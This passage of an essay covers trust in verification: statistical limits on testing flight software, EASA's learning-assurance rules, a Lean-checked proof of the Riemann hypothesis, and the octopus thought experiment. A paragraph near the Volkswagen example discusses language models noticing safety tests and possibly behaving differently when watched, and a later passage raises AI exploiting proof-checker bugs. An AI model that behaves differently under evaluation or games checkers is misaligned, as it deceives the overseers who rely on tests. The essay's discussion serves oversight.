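Suppose the software fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and has run for T hours without failing in conditions like those of real flights. The probability of such a run is e^(−λT). We can rule out any rate that makes this probability less than 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ = −ln(0.05)/T, which is about 3/T.

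A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the software probably fails fewer than three times per thousand hours. Lowering that bound to one failure per billion hours would require about three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log them, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just met it. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies (about as many as anyone can usually afford), and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

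Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after testing. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of doing so for another year. Getting better odds from the same test requires a strong prior belief in the program. In one of their examples, someone who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe beforehand that the program is that reliable. The test adds almost nothing to that belief, so the belief needs support from other evidence.

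Showing that the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England meets its reliability requirement takes far less testing, and engineers can simulate the several thousand emergencies needed. The system acts only when something has gone wrong and the reactor must shut down, so engineers state its reliability per demand rather than per hour. The requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If p is the probability of failing on a demand, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, so about 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives 4,600 because he asks for 99 per cent confidence.

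The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts who assessed it had evidence from how it was produced, an analysis of its code and intensive testing, though the tests did not statistically represent real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not one in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety then showed that one in 1,000 was enough.

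### Two attempts at a shortcut

Programmers test and repair a program many times before they finish it, and statisticians can use the failures from all those tests, not just the last clean run, to estimate its reliability. The program fails less often as faults are removed, and a reliability growth model extrapolates that trend. But the improvement slows. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Programmers tend to repair the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running.

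Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program from which programmers had removed six faults. To meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, the programmers would have had to remove 23, and the last of these alone would have taken some 340,000 years of testing to appear. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure.)

Repairs can also introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the hours without failure since the last repair. A fleet with decades of flight hours would then have to restart its count after every change to the code.

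Redundancy looks more promising. Engineers guard against worn-out parts by fitting several and taking a majority vote, so perhaps three separate teams should write the same program. If each version gets one input in a million wrong, and the versions err independently, the vote goes wrong only when at least two versions err on the same input. The probability of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per input. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in a hundred million hours.

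This argument depends on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same three programs could fail at any rate from zero to about once in a hundred hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too.

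Separate versions still help, but nobody can measure how much at the failure rates that matter. If two versions made the same error once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and testers might conclude that the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to require less of the software or to stop trying to establish its reliability by experiment, and found neither very appealing.

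### Evidence other than testing

DO-178B, the guidelines for aircraft software that the American standards body RTCA issued in 1992 and has since revised, sets no numerical failure rate. RTCA had looked at the available methods of estimating such rates and did not have enough confidence in the results. The guidelines instead describe how to develop software well and how to document it. Developers write down what the software must do, connect each requirement to the code that implements it, and review and test the result. They have to do more of this work when the consequences of failure are more serious.

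This is evidence about how people made the software, not about how often it fails, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it can support a figure like 10⁻⁹. If a development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all n projects that used it, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is generous, because a company rarely knows that its earlier programs were as reliable as it hoped.

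Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to assess. They can change as little as possible in a design that has worked, keep critical functions simple and separate, and add an independent monitor. The best option is to design the system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidance did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

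Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of code in its main protection system and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood explains how such a pair could justify a strong claim about reliability. A backup may be simple enough for engineers to be fairly sure that its design has no faults. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup has a design fault. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, both systems will fail together at most once in a million demands, even if a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take about three million demands. This independence is easier to believe in than independence between the failures of two complicated programs, because it doesn't assume that the two systems fail on different inputs.

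Not all of this applies to an airliner. A reactor can shut down and stay shut down, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying, and pilots may be unable to control some designs without the computers.

These authors argue that nobody can know software is as reliable as airlines need it to be until it has had a great deal of use. They don't deny that it can be that reliable. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent airliners had borne out what their makers said beforehand, so experienced engineers can evidently judge such things well. They can also be wrong, as in his example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but nobody had shown that it would be reliable on Ariane 5, which flew a different path. On that path, a number grew too large for the software to convert.

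### When the program learns from examples

Tracing requirements to code works only if people write both. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the aviation uses of machine learning. A neural network might find the runway in a camera image. Developers train the network on labelled pictures until it picks out the runways, without writing a rule for what a runway looks like. Werner's *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) therefore considers the older, requirement-driven certification unsuitable for such systems.

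In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Metzinger called the phrase nonsense, but EASA uses it as the title of an engineering specification, with a narrower meaning. Ferrario and Hatherley's *Update Opacity* (2026) describes correct functioning as the Act's stand-in for trustworthiness. A system counts as trustworthy in a given context if it keeps meeting explicit requirements there.

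In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a revised, non-binding concept paper. It extends earlier guidance to operations with no human user present and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

The main new idea in this work is learning assurance. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Developers must therefore show how they chose and labelled the data and whether the data represent real operations. They must also show that the model copes with cases outside its training data and with disturbances to its input. For the runway finder, a reviewer might ask how many of the pictures show snow and whether the test pictures come from airports absent from the training data.

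Developers must also define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the runway finder, these might be daylight, a minimum visibility and paved runways of a certain width. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the opening chapters of the revised concept paper, EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers can tell whether an output arose in conditions they had prepared the system for, even though they cannot point to the rule that produced it.

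The proxy is only as good as the description of the domain. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to define the domain and connect it to the network. The developers of the runway finder may list rain and fog but overlook a wet motorway that shines like a runway in low sun, just as engineers overlooked the Ariane 5 trajectory.

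Learning assurance is still subject to the statistical limits of testing. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independently chosen test images, its error rate is probably below three in a million. At one image per second, that still allows an error about every hundred hours. One error need not cause an accident, because other software can compare the image with those before and after it, and a pilot can look out of the window. The case for relying on the system therefore depends on these checks as well as on the network.

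This gives human oversight a larger role. EASA distinguishes between systems that assist a person, systems that act while a person supervises, and advanced automation, which runs with little or no human intervention. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people trust such systems too much or too little. The supervisor needs training, alerts, a way to override the system and enough time to use it. For automation with no human supervisor, mefby reports that the concept paper proposes an independent system to monitor it. That monitor would also need assurance, which will be easier to provide if it is much simpler than the system it monitors.

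EASA proposes to set requirements for a tool based on how people use its output. If an approved organisation fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces, the tool may not need qualification, the process by which regulators accept a tool. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool must qualify at a level that matches the risk. For example, an AI program that suggests where to look for cracks in X-ray images might need very little assurance if an inspector examines every image anyway. It needs much more if the inspector looks only where the program points, because the inspector would then miss the cracks that the program misses.

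The aviation industry is preparing its own rules for machine learning. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026.

Both the older guidelines and EASA's proposals require people to understand the software, but neither requires the software to understand anything. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' association ECA, which insists that labelling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding acceptable. The pilots mean their own understanding of the system, and that of its engineers and regulators. Learned systems are harder to understand, and this remains a problem after they enter service. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss updates after which the same input gives a different output and the user cannot tell why. After such an update, what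 a pilot has learned about when to ignore the runway finder may no longer apply.

### What the passenger trusts

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which suits all this engineering work. The definition mentions neither motives nor meaning, so a person, a company or a pump could satisfy it. It also sets no limit on what stakeholders may expect. An airline expects an aircraft's nose to stay down near a stall, and evidence about behaviour can support that expectation. But if users expect a chatbot to be sincere, it must be sincere to meet the definition, which raises the question of whether it has any beliefs to be sincere about.

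The word "verifiable" is the more demanding part of the ISO definition. Suppose that some flight software really will fail less than once in a billion hours. On Simion and Kelp's account, which derives a machine's obligations from its functions, a strong enough disposition to work properly makes the software trustworthy, whether or not anyone can tell. The ISO definition also requires that people can check, and nobody could have checked the failure rate by testing before the aircraft entered service. We must therefore either count indirect evidence, such as development records and design reviews, as verification or say that new airliners regularly fly with untrustworthy software. Counting the indirect evidence is more sensible, but then "verifiable" means only that competent people can examine good reasons for confidence, not that they can confirm the failure rate.

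Reliability of this kind counts as trustworthiness on philosophers' rational-choice theories, which require nothing more. Other theories attribute motives to whatever we trust. In 2010, Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes applied these theories to the technologies most likely to qualify, which were intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems that combine people and machines. They concluded that the motive-based notion does not straightforwardly apply to either, and that any notion that did apply would be very different from trustworthiness between persons.

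Perhaps, then, the passenger trusts the people who made the software. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes engineers as standing behind the things we use, so that we rely directly on a bridge and indirectly on whoever designed it. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people blamed the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, rather than the steel. He had extended an established type of bridge beyond its earlier range without enough testing. People also lost confidence in engineers generally. Many new Canadian engineers still receive a ring to remind them of their responsibility to society. Today people also blame companies and regulators for such failures.

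This picture fits flight software well. Engineers, unlike the program, can make commitments, get careless or hide bad test results. Assurance also consists largely of claims that people make to other people, and a regulator who accepts them is trusting the engineers to be honest and competent. This interpersonal trust makes sense no matter how little the software understands.

But Nickel doesn't think it explains everything people call trust in automation. As with the car's ignition, at the critical moment we rely on the device and not its makers. Engineers are also responsible for buses and bannisters, so their role cannot explain why trust in automation would be special. He suggests that we judge advanced automation by standards we also apply to people. We can say that it represents a situation correctly or incorrectly, or that it draws a good or a bad inference, without supposing that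 it has free will or moral capacities.

These standards add little for traditional flight software. An engineer may say that the program has the wrong angle, but she means that a number in its memory does not match the angle of the wing. Similarly, a stopped clock is wrong about the time only because we read it as telling the time. Calling the program wrong doesn't require it to have meaning of its own. Nickel's better example is a machine that answers questions, because we also ask whether it understood the question and whether its answer is relevant and sincere.

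He proposes two conditions for trusting an automated system with good reason. First, you must have adequate support for expecting it to do the task, such as your own experience or its designers' commitment to your interests. Second, if you knew what had influenced its behaviour and thought it over, you would have to agree that these were good reasons, given your own interests. Assurance provides the support that the first condition requires. With traditional flight software, engineers can also show that the second condition holds, by following the path from the sensor reading to the requirement about stalls. They may be unable to discover what influenced the runway finder. If it found runways by the lights beside them, it might do very well until it met a runway without lights, and a pilot who knew this would think less of the lights as a reason for its behaviour.

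Testing also assumes that the item behaves the same way on test as in use, which flight software normally does without special effort. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to cut their emissions fully only then, so the cars passed the tests but polluted on the road. A bound such as 3/T describes real use only if the tests are a fair sample of it. If they are not, running more tests without a failure does not make the bound valid.

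A language model can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without anyone intending it. During safety tests, some models have written that the situation looked like a test. Testers can't assume that such a model behaves the same when it takes a situation to be real, though the remark doesn't show that it behaves worse. They have to look for evidence, for example by making tests harder to tell from ordinary use or by monitoring the model after release. They would need this evidence even if the model didn't understand what a test is. Volkswagen's software understood nothing, yet it could detect a test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car's wheels turned.

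## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: trusting a proof checker

Engineers cannot run an airliner's software for three billion hours before the first passengers board, so they rely on a sample of its behaviour and on evidence about how people made it. But a mathematical proof has a finite number of steps, so a program can check every one. In November 2026, programs checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, this way. The experts who ran the checks declared the proof correct within about a day, although nobody could explain all of it.

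The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where it equals 0 determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Riemann conjectured that all these zeros have real part ½, except for some well-understood ones called trivial zeros.

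On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge chose not to publish it and said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He published only code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The code consisted of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments.

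Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had recently explained, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), what to ask about such code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a bug in the checker. Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files had compiled by late afternoon on the day of the release. By that evening, two independently written checkers had accepted the complete proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

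The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions favourably and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's own checker had accepted the files one by one, though Maier reports that its slower check of the whole exported proof was still running on 22 November.

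Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also finished his checks on 21 November and found no errors. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted this version after five hours.

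### Checking by rule

A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line, like this example from the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The word `example` introduces a theorem without a name. The statement comes after the colon and the proof after `:=`. Here the proof is a single command, `rfl`. The name is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean translates the command into a full proof in a much plainer language and passes it to the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs.

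In the plainer language, 1 is the successor of 0, and 2 is the successor of 1. Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. The kernel can replace 1 + 1 with the successor of 1 + 0, and then replace 1 + 0 with 1. That leaves the successor of 1, which is 2. Both sides of the equation are now the same expression, so reflexivity applies and the kernel accepts the proof. If the equation had been 1 + 1 = 3, the two sides would not have matched, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

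Longer proofs use more rules, but the kernel checks them the same way. It computes which statement a proof establishes and compares that with the statement the author claims to have proved. It can do this without a concept of number, and in this respect it resembles Searle in his room, matching Chinese characters by shape.

The kernel's check also doesn't depend on where the proof came from. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains that the commands that build proofs can be as complicated as anyone likes, because the kernel examines only what they produce. The Lean manual classes unreviewed proofs from any AI as "malicious" and recommends its strictest checks for them. Someone who thought Alpöge was a fraud and Claude was a random text generator would have the same reason to accept the theorem as someone who admired them both.

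The files are also programs, so running them could damage a computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier AI-generated proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel may contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that each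 program had omitted a different check, and that these omissions let the false proof pass both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the field, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when your own breaks down. De Moura's account contains a partial answer. After the Collatz affair, a search for further mistakes in Lean's kernel found several, and nanoda caught every one. But the affair shows that independence offers less protection here than in aircraft, because someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for one that both checkers get wrong, while nobody chooses the weather to defeat two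 programs at once.

Joachim Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that this proof assumes set theory is consistent. The proof also concerns the checker's source code, so a fault in the compiler that turns the code into a running program could still do harm. A second version, con-ron, uses a different compiler to reduce that risk. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) treats the worry about cheating as still theoretical, because he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

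The proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland's audit found only the three standard ones. Under these, two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and things grouped together as equivalent count as equal within the grouping. The audit would also have exposed a missing proof. Lean users can write `sorry` in place of one, as Abramov (2025) does for 2 = 2 in *The Math Is Haunted*, but Lean then lists an additional axiom. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that translates a version of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who accept those assumptions have little reason to worry about Lean's logic.

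Hardware faults could also cause a wrong result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of possible causes, which includes the operating system and even cosmic rays. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file, so a stray fault in one machine is not a serious worry.

### The statement that people had to read

All these checks together establish only that the files prove the statement they contain. No checker can establish that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's version, which Sutherland reproduces, has six parts, shown here in order:

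| Lean | What it means |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | The name stands for the proposition that follows, which can be true or false: |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1), |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then s has real part ½. |

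The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the clause with `¬∃` excludes the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without the clause the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The ½ in the conclusion also depends on a convention. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1 / 2 would be 0 if it were a natural number. The real part of s is a real number, so here 1 / 2 means one half.

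Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the clause `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's definition gives it a value of about −0.977 there, a by-product of Lean's convention that 1/0 is 0. Loeffler's earliest formal statement lacked the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the accidental value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is not 0, so the clause makes no difference, but only people who knew what the zeta function was supposed to be could see that this needed checking.

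A false statement does limited damage, since nobody should be able to prove it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false because it doesn't exclude 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one would be worse. If a release quietly redefined `riemannZeta` as a function that is never 0, the theorem would be true, easy to prove and worthless. To check for such changes, two programs compared Alpöge's theorem, including every definition its statement depends on, with a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and found an exact match.

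That leaves the definitions in Mathlib. Experts have read them, and people have used them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes. Maier mentions another check, in which volunteers combined the new proof with existing work to derive Robin's inequality, which limits the size of the sum of a number's divisors. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who distrusts Lean's definition of the zeta function can therefore start from a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

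People supplied understanding here, since they had to see what each clause excludes, but it is less clear that they supplied grounded meaning. Zeros of the zeta function don't cause activity in a mathematician's brain the way flies do in a frog's, so a causal theory of representation has trouble explaining how even people think about them.

### When the code covers less than the paper

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches the kind of sign error that a tired reader misses, because the expressions on the two sides no longer match.

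However, the Lean code that comes with a paper may not prove its main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could have concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

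Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof like this supports the theorem but does not show whether the written argument is sound.

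### Relying on a computer's word

Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to show that four colours are enough to colour any map. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Thomas Tymoczko, who held that mathematicians could know this theorem only from experience, as they know facts in physics, because their knowledge depended on the reliability of a machine.

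Tyler Burge took the opposite view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), building on his *Content Preservation* (1993). He starts from his Acceptance Principle. As Graham states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), you are entitled to accept a proposition that you find intelligible and that is presented to you as true, unless you have stronger reasons not to. You don't have to be able to give reasons for accepting it.

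Burge argued that intelligible content normally comes from a rational source, or from something that serves reason, as memory does. One function of reason is to present truths, so there is some presumption that intelligible content is true. Rational people also lie, but Burge replied that a lie, though it may serve the liar's interests, conflicts with that function of reason and so departs from the normal case. This reply is open to doubt, because we seem to learn from experience how often people lie.

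Burge also compares relying on others with relying on memory. In a long deduction, you depend on memory for the early lines, but "I remember line three" is not a premise of the proof. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that for Burge, perceiving other people's words likewise makes a thought available without adding to its justification. So reading a result on a screen need not make mathematical knowledge empirical, although experience, such as news of a bug, can still undermine it.

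On this account, the content must be intelligible to the person who accepts it, but the computer need not understand anything, provided that it serves the reason of the people who built and use it. Burge offers a principled case for object trust in a system without grounded meaning, but the presumption he describes is weak. Maier notes that people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so everyone had a strong reason not to take Alpöge's word, or Claude's. Mathematicians overcame this doubt with compilation records, lists of axioms and comparisons of statements, all of which they can cite. The presumption also covers a chatbot's false answers, because they are as intelligible as its true ones.

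### Two older objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mechanical verification could not earn the kind of belief mathematicians give to proofs. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who look for holes in it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. Confidence in the theorem grows as the proof survives this treatment. In their view, nobody would do the same for a formal verification of a program, because it is too long and tedious.

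Events in November 2026 count against this prediction. Experts are confident of the result, though nobody has read the 17 million lines. Careful human reading did no better that week. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, and that people using AI models found problems within about eight hours.

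Still, the social process remained. People spent months attacking the checkers, and years using and correcting Mathlib's definitions. De Millo and his colleagues were also right that a proof should give mathematicians ideas, and 17 million uncommented lines do not do that. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the argument with several AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

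In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, James Fetzer (1988) argued that the appeal to social processes missed the real difficulty, since a community can agree on an invalid proof. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, from a program running on a physical machine. Logic can establish facts about the algorithm, but no proof can settle whether a machine will behave accordingly, because that is an empirical question.

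This is correct, and it applies even to con-leche, whose proof doesn't cover a faulty processor. How much it matters depends on what the program is for. Flight software has to move an aircraft's control surfaces, so a proof about the algorithm leaves out part of what passengers need. A proof checker only has to give the right verdict, and people who doubt it can run another checker on another machine. Human readers are physical too, and they make mistakes. Fetzer's argument rules out certainty, but it isn't a reason to prefer a referee to six checkers.

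### Tasks without an exact statement

The method works because people can read a short statement instead of a long proof, but even in mathematics the statement is not always short. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Buzzard reports that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and that he has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He adds that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

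De Millo and his colleagues recognized that a program begins as an informal wish, and that no formal method can turn that wish into an exact specification. Engineers could prove that flight software never commands an angle above a stated limit, but they would still need to know that the limit suits the aircraft and that the sensor measures the angle correctly.

For many requests to language models, nobody can write the specification. Suppose you ask for a letter to your sister that will end a quarrel. A program could check its length, its spelling and whether it mentions the money she lent you, but not whether it is tactful, because you have no exact statement of tact. You would have to read the letter and judge for yourself. If you had asked for advice because you no longer trusted your own judgement of your sister, you would be relying on the source again, and it would matter what kind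 of source it was.

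## The octopus thought experiment: whether text alone can give meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) tell a story about a woman who relies on a source without knowing what kind of source it is. The woman, A, and another English speaker, B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, who cannot see either island, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

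At first A may notice nothing, because most of the messages are small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But he has noticed that they appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B used to answer such messages with praise, so he replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied with that. Finally, an angry bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means. A would have discovered the deception at this point, but the bear kills her before she can.

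The argument behind the story is about training data. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intention a speaker uses it to convey. To understand e is to get from e to i. These intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intentions, so it has nothing to learn the intentions from. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

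Bender and Koller make the same point with an example about code. Suppose we train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, but never show it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. They concede that the test is unfair, since nothing in the training prepared the model for it, but reply that this is what they want to show.

### What Bender and Koller predicted

The story combines the claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean with the prediction that its replies will eventually reveal this. The reason given is that people keep talking about new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. One can accept the claim without the prediction, as Searle did with his Chinese room, which gives good answers without understanding them.

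Bender and Koller tested the prediction on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. When they asked it for help with a bear and some sticks, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then "run faster to the store". They also gave it "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They argued that no model trained purely on text could do this sum.

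That part of the prediction failed the same year. GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost without error when the prompt contained a few worked examples. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

Today's chatbots don't refute the claim about meaning, however, because they aren't language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Developers also train them on human rankings, images and the results of running programs, and Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond text. GPT-3 is a harder case for their claim because it was trained only on text. But they had already answered a similar objection, writing that if models trained only on text learned to translate accurately,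 accurate translation might not require understanding.

That answer would protect the claim however well a system performed. But if a system that understands nothing can do arithmetic, translate and explain how to fend off a bear, then its lack of understanding is no reason for A to ignore its advice. A was in danger because the octopus's advice was bad. One reason it was bad is that the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes advice from people who have encountered bears.

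The octopus also wrongs A by pretending to be B, and this wrong has nothing to do with meaning. Her trust is interpersonal, since she believes a fellow castaway is trying to help her. It would be misplaced even if the octopus spoke perfect English and gave excellent advice. A chatbot doesn't deceive people in this way if they know it is a chatbot.

### What a learner can get from assertions

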